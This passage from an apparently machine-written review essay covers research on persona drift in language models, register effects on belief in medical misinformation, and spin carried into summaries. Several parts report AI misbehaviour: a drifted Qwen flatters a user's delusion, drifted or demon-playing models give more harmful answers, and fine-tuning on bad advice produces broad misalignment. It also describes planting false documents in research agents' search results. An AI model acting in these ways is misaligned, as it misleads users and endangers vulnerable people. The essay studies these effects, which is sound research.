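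On a scale from 0 to 1, the persona pattern overlapped with the style pattern by 0.18 and with the topic pattern by 0.10. About 82% of the persona pattern therefore lay outside style, but the 0.18 overlap is still more than a hundred times what two random patterns of that size would share. Character and style are thus mostly separate in this model but not independent. A change of tone might slightly shift the model's representation of who is speaking without replacing it.

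The persona pattern also had a causal role. When Nadaf removed it from the model's activity throughout a fine-tuning run on bad advice, misaligned answers to unrelated questions fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. But the model also failed to learn the bad advice itself, so the intervention may have blocked learning altogether rather than just stopping the bad advice from affecting other answers. These results come from one model, and the prompts named the speaker's character outright, which gives a model more information than it has when it must infer the character from the prose.

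### Drift in long conversations

A model can leave its usual persona without being assigned another. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied this persona drift in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its average internal activity in each. They subtracted the average over the roles from the activity of the model answering as itself. The model's position along the resulting direction, which they call the Assistant Axis, measures how close it is to its default character at any moment.

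Pushing the models away from the Assistant end made them more likely to adopt other personas. When told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Pushing harder made Llama and Gemma write in mystical, theatrical prose. So a change of persona can bring a voice with it, and the mystical tone of the chakra conversation described earlier could be a result of drift as much as a cause. The association seems to form before models are trained to be the Assistant. In models that had only been pre-trained, a push towards the Assistant end produced more speakers who described themselves as therapists or consultants and fewer who spoke of a spiritual purpose.

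Lu and colleagues then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Conversations about coding or writing kept the tested models near the Assistant end. Conversations with emotionally distressed users, and philosophical ones about the nature of AI, moved them far from it.

The user's latest message mattered most. Its meaning alone predicted 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. This fits the scripted argument about consciousness, in which a truth probe's scores swung back and forth with each speaker. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept the models in their default character. Requests to write in a particular authorial voice, such as one for something "rougher, more ironic", were among the messages that moved them away from it.

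That last finding comes closest in this work to showing that voice is a cause. But the models were instructed to produce a voice, and the example instruction also asked for a hint of spiritualism, which is content. Lu and colleagues did not ask the models afterwards what they believed.

Distance from the Assistant is also a poor guide to what the new character thinks. Models were more likely to answer a harmful question when their previous, first reply was further from the Assistant end, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, and models playing the demon gave more harmful answers. Leaving the default persona makes other outlooks possible, and the one a model adopts depends on the role.

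Drift also occurs in ordinary work. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions of programmers working with AI coding agents, some of them thousands of steps long. They copied the context at various points and added an unrelated question to the copy, such as what the model's favourite programming language was. After a real session, a model might choose Python and praise its quick feedback, whereas after meaningless filler text of the same length it typically answered that it had no preferences.

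Ding and colleagues scored such replies from 0 to 3 on how closely they matched the usual assistant manner. In a test of 23 models on one session, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower than with the filler. The drop often appeared by the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily. Text from an unrelated session, or from the same session in shuffled order, had a similar effect, so the model was not gradually taking on one programmer's personality.

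Lu and colleagues found that coding keeps models in character, but they measured a direction in the model's activity during coding. Ding and colleagues measured the wording of its answers to personal questions afterwards, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Ding and colleagues define drift as a change of register and make no claim about a hidden persona. A model that names Python may have acquired a preference, or it may just have stopped adding the usual disclaimer.

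A competing explanation of drift doesn't require the model to infer anything about speakers. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes the hypothesis that a model attends less and less to its opening instructions as the conversation grows, until newer text outweighs them. That may well explain why models lose personas assigned in a system prompt, which earlier work observed within eight rounds of conversation. It fits the coding sessions less well, because filler of equal length should have weakened the instructions' influence just as much.

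### Bringing a model back

Lu and colleagues corrected drift by setting a limit on it, a method they call activation capping. At certain layers, they replaced the model's activity *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0),

where *v* is the Assistant Axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's current position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. As an invented example, take *v* to have length 1 and τ to be 5. If the model is at 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it has slipped to 3, the minimum is −2, and the formula adds 2 units of *v* to bring it back to 5.

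Harmful replies to prompts that assign the model a bad character fell by nearly 60% when the limit was set near the Assistant's typical position. Scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction-following and emotional intelligence hardly changed.

One of Lu and colleagues' case studies concerns belief more directly. A user became convinced that they were uncovering a new kind of mind in Qwen and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen, by then far from the Assistant end, answered, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real." When the researchers replayed the user's messages with the cap in place, Qwen hedged about AI consciousness and encouraged healthier behaviour. Restoring the persona evidently also changed which claims the model would endorse. However, the drifted model may have been flattering the user rather than accepting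 the theory, and Lu and colleagues read its replies as sycophancy.

Capping requires access to a model's internals, and none of the three models was among the most capable available. Ding and colleagues instead inserted a short text exchange that reminded the model of its identity and demonstrated the expected style of answer. This restored the usual manner in nearly all the models they measured. Results with placebo exchanges suggested that the reminder of identity was not essential and that the insertion generally reset the model's register. This is some of the better evidence that a little text in a given style can restore a model's usual manner, but it does not show whether the model's opinions about the outside world would change too.

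### When style and outlook come apart

A persona does not always replace the model's own tendencies. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) turned books and scripts into simulated worlds, had models play the characters, and compared each decision with what the same model did without the persona. In about three choices out of four, the model's default action was already one the character could have taken. Where the two differed, the model was more cautious than the character. A model can evidently maintain a character's identity while its own habits limit how boldly that character acts.

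Outlook can also change while some features of style stay the same. In *LLMpedia* (2026), models wrote encyclopaedia articles under different political personas. The left-leaning persona mentioned more progressive figures, the conservative one mentioned more established institutional figures, and their articles shared few three-word phrases. But the articles used small words such as "the" and "of" at nearly identical rates, with similarity scores of 0.96 to 0.98. These high scores are not very surprising, because most English prose uses such words at similar rates, but they do show that a slanted article need not have an unusual voice in every respect.

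*Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) appears to be the published experiment closest to a test of style alone. It compared models' answers to the same simple questions in ordinary chat and in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. When asked for a colour, one Claude model, Fable, never answered "cerulean" in chat but always did in JSON. It chose "carpenter" as an occupation 0% of the time in chat and 90% of the time in JSON. In 31 of the 44 models, the JSON answers were more generic overall.

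So a change of style can alter how a model describes itself, even when nobody has given it a reason to change. But JSON is an unusual style, because it suggests a computer program more than a person with opinions and leaves little room for hedging or explanation. The questions also had no right answer. Format alone should have less effect on a question such as whether Noctavine improves sleep, because there is evidence about it.

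## Does an authoritative register make false claims more believable to a model?

Models accept false medical advice much more often when it appears in a hospital discharge note than when it appears on a health forum. The notes and forum posts in the best-known experiment contained different claims, so it can't show that clinical prose is the reason. Experiments that present the same claim in several styles find that style matters, though most also change something besides style.

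### False advice in hospital notes

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026) described the experiment in *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They started with real hospital discharge notes, and two physicians inserted one fabricated recommendation into each. One note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. Physicians also chose 140 forum posts containing misinformation from a pool of more than 760. A third set consisted of short clinical scenarios that physicians had checked.

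Accounts of the study's size differ. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, an announcement from the lead researchers' institution, reports nine models and more than a million prompts. A commentary from the University of Nebraska Medical Center reports 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, and Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* also reports 20 models. The larger figures probably describe the published study.

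Science-Based Medicine reports that, with a neutral prompt, the models accepted the false advice in 46% of cases from discharge notes, 9% from the forums and 32% overall. The notes and forums contained different errors, although the article describes them as the "same false claims" in different styles. Physicians invented the errors in the notes for the experiment, whereas the forum errors were rumours already in circulation, such as the idea that certain foods can replace prescription blood thinners. A model's training data probably contains many rebuttals of a popular rumour and few, if any, of the cold-milk advice. The fabricated recommendation also appeared in a real patient's record, which may have made it look more plausible.

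The clinical scenarios are a further reason to doubt that medical prose is enough to make a model believe a claim, unless they read very differently from discharge notes. Physicians had written or checked them too, yet models seldom accepted the false claims in them. The experiment does not support a conclusion as strong as Eyal Klang's. Klang, one of the senior researchers, says in Mount Sinai's announcement that how a claim is written matters more to these models than whether it is correct.

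Acceptance rates also varied widely between models. GPT-4o, now an old model, accepted 10.6% of the false statements, while the small Gemma 3 4B accepted up to 64%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged above 45%, and those with more than 30 billion usually stayed below 25%.

Omar and colleagues also reworded the prompts using ten logical fallacies. For the appeal to authority, they wrote that a senior clinician with over 20 years of experience fully endorsed the recommendation. This raised overall acceptance from 32% to 35%, while a "slippery slope" argument raised it to 34%. Both increased acceptance of the discharge notes but made no real difference to the forum posts. An appeal to popularity reduced overall acceptance to about one in eight, so the models seem to have treated a claim's popularity as a reason to doubt it.

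The rise of three percentage points is weak evidence of deference to doctors. In Science-Based Medicine's examples, the user asks whether the text contains anything medically incorrect in the neutral prompt, and whether the statement is correct in the authority prompt. A model inclined to answer "yes" would reject the advice in the first case and accept it in the second. The endorsement also came from the user's prompt, so the result is little evidence about the effect of the document's register.

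### Relevance and source labels

An older experiment suggested that style hardly mattered. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein asked models contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. With each question, they supplied two paragraphs from real web pages that supported opposite answers. They defined a paragraph's win rate as the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer that paragraph supported.

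Wan and colleagues then had a model edit the paragraphs and compared the results with a control edit that only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective left the win rate about the same or lowered it. Adding an opening line that said the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. They concluded that models relied too much on relevance and largely ignored signs of credibility that people use.

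That result is now mainly of historical interest. The models included Llama 2 and an early GPT-4, and the prompt instructed them to use only the supplied text, which left them little room to doubt it. Some style edits rewrote whole paragraphs, and a more technical version may have shared fewer words with the question.

More recent models do respond to the name of a source, even without any prose. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, building or event. They attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, individual or social media account, and measured how much the labels changed the probability of each answer. The models generally favored government agencies most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 favored both government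 agencies and newspapers over individuals and social media users.

The tables removed differences in style, and the models could not have already known the fictional details, so the label alone was enough to produce a preference. A hospital's name might likewise lead a model to favor a discharge note, however the note is written. But repeating the information from a less trusted source could reverse the preference.

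### The same claim in different styles

In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) took 3,462 facts, replaced the correct answer in each with a wrong one, and used templates to vary how a user expressed each false claim in 19 ways. The table lists the types of expression that differed significantly from a random ranking, averaged over 16 models.

| What varied | More persuasive than average | Less persuasive than average |
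|---|---|---|
| **Form** | Commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), suppositions | Counterfactuals, questions |
| **Source** | Appeals to authority | Reports of someone's belief ("My brother believes…") |
| **Certainty** | – | Weak ("might be") |
| **Tone** | Formal, child-directed, emotional | – |

A model counted as persuaded only if it answered both that London was the capital and that Paris was not. Du and colleagues used only facts that the model had answered correctly without the false statement. Their measure was C / (C + M), where C is the number of cases in which the model's answers matched the false statement and M the number in which they matched its original answer. A model with 30 cases of the first kind, 70 of the second and 20 with contradictory answers would score 30%, because the formula leaves out the contradictory cases.

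A formal tone made false claims more persuasive, but so did "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London," so respect for official language doesn't easily explain the effect. The successful types may instead share another feature, such as leaving little room for disagreement. Suppositions also ranked high, but a model that answers "yes" after "Suppose London is the capital of France" may only be accepting the premise of a hypothetical question. The measure therefore includes some cooperation as well as belief. The models were fairly small, with 1 to 30 billion weights, and in two of the three families the larger ones were harder to persuade.

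*Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) found much larger effects in a single model when a note in the prompt argued for a wrong answer. Assertive wording raised the error rate by 16 percentage points compared with hedged wording, or by 27 if the note also gave a rationale. Signing the note as the session organiser instead of another participant added about 10 points, and signing it as a named professor added about 25. A hedged note from a participant produced 6.6% errors, while an assertive note from the organiser in the same position produced 49.9%. Assertiveness is part of a voice, but assertive and hedged wordings also make slightly different claims.

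Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of a document's register in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*. They studied research agents, which search for sources and then write a report. For each of 100 research tasks, they devised a false conclusion and had a model write documents supporting it in the style of a scientific paper, a blog, a news article or a social media post. They planted these documents among the agents' search results and counted only reports that endorsed the conclusion, not those that just mentioned or quoted it.

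| Reports endorsing the false conclusion (%) | Paper | Blog | News | Post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Six open-source set-ups (average)** | 61.0 | 53.0 | 44.0 | 37.5 |
| **Gemini Deep Research** | 54 | 41 | 34 | 28 |

Without planted documents, none of the reports from the open-source set-ups reached the false conclusion. In all six set-ups, papers were the most effective style and posts the least. Zhu and colleagues also varied the standing of the institution behind the document, and average endorsement fell from 61.0% for high-authority institutions to 46.2% for low-authority ones. This was a smaller drop than between papers and posts. In Gemini, however, the institution mattered more than the style, and endorsement fell from 54% to 8%.

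These figures show that presentation matters, but they don't isolate the effect of voice. The model wrote each document from scratch, so the documents shared only the false conclusion. A fake paper is likely to contain a method and some results, which a short post has no room for. Blogs were also more persuasive than news articles in five of the six set-ups, which we wouldn't expect if models deferred to official prose.

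The agents could recognise the documents as misleading when that was their task. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with web search all judged misleading, and three of those models also powered the agents that later endorsed the conclusions. In one of the two frameworks, asking the agents to verify their evidence reduced endorsement from 60–76% to 37–57%. Much of the endorsement may therefore come from failing to check sources during a long task.

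### Whether the speaker suits the language

Scientific vocabulary does not help every speaker. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, asked six models to rate the credibility of impressive-sounding but meaningless statements attributed to either a physicist or a spiritual leader. In an earlier study, people in 24 countries had rated the scientist higher, even when the statements used New Age language. The models instead rated the spiritual leader higher in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt format, and the other two were ties.

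Guan then kept the sentence structure and replaced the New Age terms with words such as "entropy" and "decoherence". Ten of the 12 combinations now favoured the physicist. Most of the change came from the spiritual leader, whose ratings fell by 0.40 to 4.60 points on a seven-point scale. The physicist's ratings never rose by more than 0.89 points.

Neither version had any real content, so a difference in credibility could not come from a better argument. This makes it one of the cleanest comparisons of register, although it used only two statements of each kind and measured credibility rather than belief in a checkable claim. The physics vocabulary did little to make a statement more credible to the models. Its main effect was to lower the credibility of a speaker who would not be expected to use it.

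The effect of a prestigious source also depends on the kind of claim. In *Confident but Conflicted* (2026), more prestigious sources moved four models slightly towards clearly false claims, and the World Health Organization produced the largest shift. With absolutist claims, the same sources moved all four models further away, perhaps because the models treated such wording as unlikely to come from those organisations.

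### When trusting a register is reasonable

It may be reasonable for a model to trust hospital notes more than forum posts. Suppose 98% of the advice in discharge notes is sound, compared with 60% in forum posts, and the model's own medical knowledge counts 100 to 1 against the cold-milk advice. Taking both into account, the model should put the chance that the advice is sound at about 33% if it appears in a discharge note and about 1.5% if it appears in a forum post.

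The calculation is easiest in odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Advice in a note starts at 98 to 2, or 49 to 1. Dividing by 100 to account for the model's own knowledge leaves odds of 0.49. That is a probability of 0.49 / 1.49, or about 33%. Forum advice starts at 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, and the same division leaves odds of 0.015, a probability of about 1.5%.

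Weight of evidence is the change that a piece of evidence makes to the logarithm of the odds:

*w* = log [*p*₂ / (1 − *p*₂)] − log [*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)],

where *p*₁ is the probability before the evidence and *p*₂ the probability after it. Using base-10 logarithms and multiplying by ten gives the weight in decibans.

| | Discharge note | Forum post |
|---|---|---|
| **Log odds from the source's record** | +16.9 | +1.8 |
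| **Weight of the model's own knowledge** | −20.0 | −20.0 |
| **Log odds after both** | −3.1 | −18.2 |
| **Probability that the advice is sound** | 33% | 1.5% |

The model's knowledge has the same weight in both columns, but it lowers the probability from 98% to 33% for the note and from 60% to 1.5% for the forum post. A sensible reader would therefore be about 22 times as confident in the false advice when it came from a note, so the gap that Omar and colleagues found between notes and forum posts is not in itself evidence of a mistake.

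Even at 33%, a sensible reader forced to answer yes or no would reject the advice in both settings. If the model's background knowledge were weaker, counting only 10 to 1 against the advice, the probabilities would be 83% for the note and 13% for the post, so the model would accept the advice in the note and reject it in the post. In practice, it should question the note at much lower probabilities than 83%, because a one-in-three chance that the advice is sound is too low to justify using it to treat a bleeding patient.

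Some evidence suggests that models give more weight to what they know well. In *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) asked each question in seven paraphrased forms and treated consistent answers as a sign of strong memory. Models resisted contrary evidence more often on questions where their memory was stronger. But several paraphrases of the same evidence persuaded them more than added detail did. This looks like an error, because a restatement from the same source adds almost no support for a claim.

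Trusting a register becomes a mistake when its track record no longer applies. The 98% figure is for real discharge notes, and anyone can imitate their prose. Suppose imitators write a fifth of all clinical-sounding advice, and only 10% of their advice is sound. The overall share of sound advice then drops to about 80%, and the model's belief in the cold-milk advice should drop from 33% to about 4%.

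A warning should also reduce trust. The neutral prompt in the hospital experiment included an instruction to look for errors. A reader who knew that half the recommendations in both settings were fabricated would learn nothing from the register, and their belief should be about 1% in each setting. The prompt didn't include that figure, so it is unclear how much the warning should have lowered the models' trust.

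A researcher could test for misplaced trust by putting one claim in both registers, asking the model for a probability each time, and comparing the log odds. In the invented case, the gap should be about 15 decibans (16.9 − 1.8). A larger gap would mean the model trusts clinical prose more than its record warrants. Finding the true record for each register would be the difficult part.

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models experimental results about biological hypotheses, one at a time. They measured how much each result changed a model's log odds (its weight of evidence) and compared these changes with how often the hypotheses turned out to be supported. All the models overreacted, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The worst was a small Qwen model answering without reasoning, whose updates were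 about eight times too large. Because the results came in a fixed format, the experiment does not show whether an official register makes the overreaction worse.

Models can learn from a source's record when they see it. In another experiment, Guan showed them 20 weeks of river forecasts by two villagers, one right 18 times and the other 10 times. The models rated a new forecast 15.5 to 41.1 points more likely to be true, out of 100, when the better forecaster endorsed it than when the worse one did. If both river levels were equally likely beforehand, the records justify a gap of roughly 40 points, so some models used the record well and others too little. With a register, models don't see a record of, for example, how often discharge notes are right, so they have to rely on whatever association they learned in training.

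### Believing an official voice and speaking in it

None of these experiments required a model to adopt the source's voice before judging the claim. In the hospital experiment, the models returned verdicts in a fixed, machine-readable format. Du and colleagues asked for yes-or-no answers, and the research agents wrote reports regardless of the planted document's style. Any effect that register had on belief in these studies therefore required only that the model read the text.

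Science-Based Medicine reports that models fine-tuned for medicine often did worse in the hospital experiment than general-purpose ones. Training on clinical text may have made them both sound more like doctors and trust doctors' prose more. But such models can also differ from general-purpose ones in size and safety training, so the comparison can't show that sounding like doctors made them do worse.

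A model can also state a claim in an official register without believing it. Suppose a patient tells a hospital chatbot that an aunt swears by cold milk for a bleeding oesophagus, and a model turns the chat into a clinical note. Clinical notes favour short, flat statements, so the aunt's tip might become "Cold milk advised for symptom relief", even though the model may have no view about milk. The note could then mislead later readers, as spin in medical abstracts can. Text that imitates a trusted role may also affect which instructions a model follows, as well as what it believes.

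The note is written in clinical prose and doesn't mention the aunt. If the next model to read it bases its estimate on register, as in the invented case, it would give the advice a 33% chance of being true instead of 1.5%, although nobody has added any evidence.

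## Do summaries pass on the slant of their source?

Language models' summaries tend to keep the slant of their source, even when they lose its style. Slant here means the source's stance and its choice of what to stress and what to leave out. The hospital note that turned an aunt's tip into medical advice was a made-up example, but researchers have measured a similar effect with reports of real cancer trials.

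### Thirty cancer trials, each reported twice

Busy doctors often read only the abstract of a scientific article, the short summary at the top. When a trial fails to show that a treatment works, its authors can still write a hopeful abstract, for instance by emphasizing a minor result that came out well. Researchers call this spin, reporting that makes a study's results look better than its data support. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that spin appears in about 60% of abstracts for trials whose main result is not statistically significant.

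Twenty-two models read 30 pairs of abstracts that Isabelle Boutron and colleagues had prepared in 2014 for a study of human readers. The abstracts reported trials that had found no significant benefit on their main outcomes. One abstract in each pair contained spin, and Boutron's team had edited the other to remove it, staying within 25 words of the original length. They had also replaced the treatments' names with labels such as "treatment A" and removed the names of authors and journals, so that readers could not be influenced by reputation.

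The models answered five questions about each abstract on a scale from 0 to 10, including whether treatment A would benefit patients. Spin raised their answers to that question by 3.38 points on average, compared with 0.71 points for the clinicians and cancer researchers Boutron's team had asked. The increase was larger for every model than for the experts, ranging from 1.24 points for BioMedGPT 7B to 6.05 for AlpaCare 7B. Both are medical models, so specialist training did not reliably protect against spin. The increase was 2.50 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.13 for GPT-4o.

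The experts also rated the spun studies as less rigorous (by 0.59 points) and less important (by 0.38), which suggests the spin made them a little suspicious. The models generally marked the studies down less, if at all.

Many of the models could recognise spin when asked. Given a definition and a yes/no question, they were right 67% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time, but its benefit ratings still rose by 2.50 points. Zhu and colleagues' research agents had a similar problem with planted documents. Being able to spot a slanted text evidently doesn't help a model much when the question is about something else.

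### What the neutral versions changed

This experiment comes closest to testing wording alone with the underlying trial held fixed, but Boutron's editors changed more than the wording. One pair of abstracts describes a trial comparing two drugs for advanced breast cancer. Both versions give the main result, that the cancer took a median of 5.4 months to progress with treatment A and 3.4 months with the other drug, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.43). One difference between the versions is only in wording. In the published abstract, treatment A is "as effective as" the other drug, and in the edited one it is "not more effective than" the other drug.

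The editors also removed a comparison in which 42.2% of patients benefited from treatment A and 36.1% from the other drug. They added the death rates, which were slightly worse for treatment A (35.4% versus 33.5%). A reader who thinks less of treatment A after reading the edited version may be responding to the death rates.

In another pair, the published abstract focused on a subgroup of women with mildly abnormal test results. The new procedure found more disease in this subgroup (14.4% against 11.4%, P = 0.035 on a one-sided test). The edited version gave the figures for all the women, 21.8% and 19.9%, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit at 7 after reading the published abstract and 3 after reading the edited version. Some of that gap is reasonable, because the two versions report different numbers.

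The same changes of content moved the experts' answers by 0.71 points, so the remaining 2.67 points of the models' shift need another explanation. The models may have accepted the stated conclusions where the experts looked at the numbers. They may also use more of the scale than people do, in which case the comparison exaggerates how easily the models are swayed.

Both versions of each abstract use the clipped, impersonal register of a medical journal, so the experiment varied stance and the selection of results while keeping register roughly constant. It is good evidence that a source's slant can change a model's stated belief, but it doesn't test whether a source's voice can. A version that kept every number and changed only the concluding sentence would at least separate the effect of the authors' verdict from that of their choice of results.

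### The slant survives a change of register

Yun and colleagues then asked the models to explain each abstract in words a fifth grader could understand. This greatly changed the register, from "median time to progression" to "how well the kids got better". Three models that were good at detecting spin read the summaries and answered the same questions. The table compares how much spin affected their ratings when they read the abstracts and when they read other models' summaries.

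| Rise in rated benefit due to spin (points out of 10) | Reading the abstracts | Reading the plain summaries |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| **GPT-4o Mini** | 3.57 | 3.59 |
| **OpenBioLLM 70B** | 4.40 | 4.32 |

The two columns are almost identical, so in these figures the summaries neither amplified nor reduced spin, at least for these three readers. Yun and colleagues say it remains unclear whether models amplify spin. No people rated the summaries, so a parent or a patient might react differently.

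In the sample summaries, the slant comes from which fact is placed last. OpenBioLLM 70B summarised the spun and unspun versions of an abstract for a trial of 359 patients whose cancer had spread to the brain. Both summaries state that treatment A slowed the cancer in the brain but did not help patients live longer or stay independent for longer. The summary of the spun abstract ends with the benefit, while the other ends with the finding that the treatment was no better than observation for most outcomes. Neither ending is false or sounds like a medical journal.

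In a less subtle case, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B summarised the spun abstract of a leukaemia trial in children. It wrote that survival was about the same in both groups and then, a few sentences later, that the treatment "was a good thing for survival". When given the neutral version, it wrote plainly that the treatment was no better than the usual medicine.

### Asking the model to look for spin

Yun and colleagues tried three ways of mentioning spin in the prompt, and its effect shrank. In one, they told the model correctly whether the abstract contained spin. In another, they gave the model its own earlier verdict, right or wrong. In the third, they asked the model to decide whether there was spin and then rate the treatment in the same reply.

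They also repeated the experiment with 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions, following the instructions Boutron's team had used, and no experts rated them.

| Average rise in rated benefit due to spin | 30 cancer abstracts | 150 other abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| **No remedy** | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| **Model's own earlier verdict** | 2.59 | 2.00 |
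| **Correct label** | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| **Look for spin, then rate** | 1.14 | Between 1.05 and 1.99 |

With the cancer abstracts, asking the model to look for spin worked better than telling it whether spin was present. With the larger set, the correct labels worked best and the model's own verdicts didn't help, possibly because the models were worse at detecting spin in that set (60% accuracy). Spin also had a smaller effect in the larger set when no remedy was used. This could mean that the models are less easily swayed by spin outside cancer research, but Yun and colleagues think it more likely that GPT-4o removed less of the spin than human editors would have.

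These remedies are less effective than the figures suggest. All three prompts told the model to be more sceptical of an abstract if it contained spin, so some of the improvement comes from the model following that instruction. A smaller gap also doesn't always mean better judgement. A model that gave every treatment a 2 would have no gap, and AlpaCare 7B's gap went from 6.05 to −1.29, meaning it ended up rating the spun versions lower than the neutral ones. The remedies were applied only to ratings, so these results don't show that looking for spin first would produce a fairer summary, though that would be easy to test.

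### Summaries that change the slant

A faithful summary should let the reader see any slant in its source and stay balanced if the source is balanced. Models fail at the second task too. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers counted how often the two labels differed and called this a change of framing, although the labels measure sentiment.

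The label changed in 14.5 to 16% of the review summaries for three models and in 34.5% for the fourth, the small Phi-3-mini. For the interviews, the range was 21.9 to 26.2%. Complete reversals between positive and negative were rare. The most common change in the reviews was from positive to neutral, so the models were toning down enthusiasm. If that holds for the Noctavine newsletter, an unprompted summary would more likely tone down its cheerfulness than copy it.

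In one of their examples, the summary copies the reviewer's voice but changes the slant. A customer likes a tablet's apps and looks but complains about its storage, and eventually decides to return it. GPT-3.5 summarizes the review in the first person, as if it had bought the tablet ("I enjoyed the Samsung tablet"), but it keeps most of the complaints and drops much of the praise, so the label changes from neutral to negative. Whether this is a mistake is debatable, since the customer did send the tablet back. With only three labels, a slight rewording can also move a borderline text into another category, and some of the changes may come from errors by GPT-4o-mini. All four models were small or old even in 2025.

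An instruction to be unbiased and not change the sentiment made little difference. For Llama-3-8B, the rate went from 14.5% to 15.2% on reviews and from 21.9% to 21.0% on interviews.

Sentiment is a crude measure, since a summary can take sides without sounding happy or sad. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) used the broader idea of framing to study 15,499 one-sentence summaries that 27 systems wrote of BBC articles. A summary counted as framed if it steered the reader towards one interpretation, whether through loaded words, blame or selective emphasis. For an article about mislabelled meat in South Africa, a human wrote that shops had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat as burgers and sausages, while a model wrote of a "growing scandal".

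Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed. Experts then checked 320 of the votes and agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" verdicts, but they also found framing in 16.3% of the summaries that the models had passed as neutral. Pastorino and Moosavi corrected for this with a weighted average:

framing rate = (0.778 × *F* + 0.163 × *N*) / (*F* + *N*),

where *F* is the number of summaries voted framed and *N* the number voted not framed. If the models voted 60 out of 100 summaries framed, the corrected rate would be 53%. That happens to be about the rate for human summaries of political news. The human rate for health and science was 31%.

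Many of the larger systems, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and Llama, framed more often than human writers did, and nearly all the most capable ones did so on political news. Smaller systems often framed less, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey any interpretation. Systems fine-tuned on human-written summaries of this kind also framed less, which suggests that framing isn't an unavoidable result of compressing an article into a sentence.

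The benchmark compares a model's summary with a human's summary of the same article, not with the article itself. If only the model's summary calls an affair a scandal, the model may have passed on a slant from the article that the human editor removed, or it may have introduced the slant itself. The framing rate counts these opposite failures as the same thing.

### Claims that grow in the summary

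Summaries sometimes make broader claims than their sources. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They checked whether the summaries dropped limits on who or how many a result applied to, moved a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

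One trial found that two specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added a general judgement about safety. Many of the changes were milder, such as replacing "was associated" with "is associated".

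The models' summaries had about twice the odds of containing a broad conclusion as the original abstracts. For full articles, summaries by three of the models had 4.85 times the odds of containing one, compared with summaries that experts wrote for a medical newsletter. Claude models broadened conclusions least, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts in this respect.

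These errors are nearly the reverse of copying a source's voice, since a summary that stuck more closely to the source's wording would have been more accurate. Only 20 of the 100 abstracts from medical journals contained a broad conclusion, compared with 88 of the 100 from general science journals. The medical register includes careful limits and the past tense, which the models tended to drop. In the simplest condition, Llama 3.3 70B put broad conclusions into 89 of its 100 medical summaries and ChatGPT-4o into 65.

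The models may still have been imitating scientists. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generics in science communication* that scientists often write sentences such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which don't indicate how many patients benefit, and that models frequently adopt this style when they summarise. A model could have learned the style from science writing in general and then applied it to an abstract whose authors had been careful to avoid it.

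Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. DeepSeek's count for the medical abstracts rose from 46 to 87, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the result to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test that explanation. Yun and colleagues had more success with a prompt that described a specific fault and told the model to check for it. The two studies measured different things and can't be compared directly, but "look for claims that go beyond the patients studied" seems a more promising instruction than "be accurate".

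### When the speaker disappears

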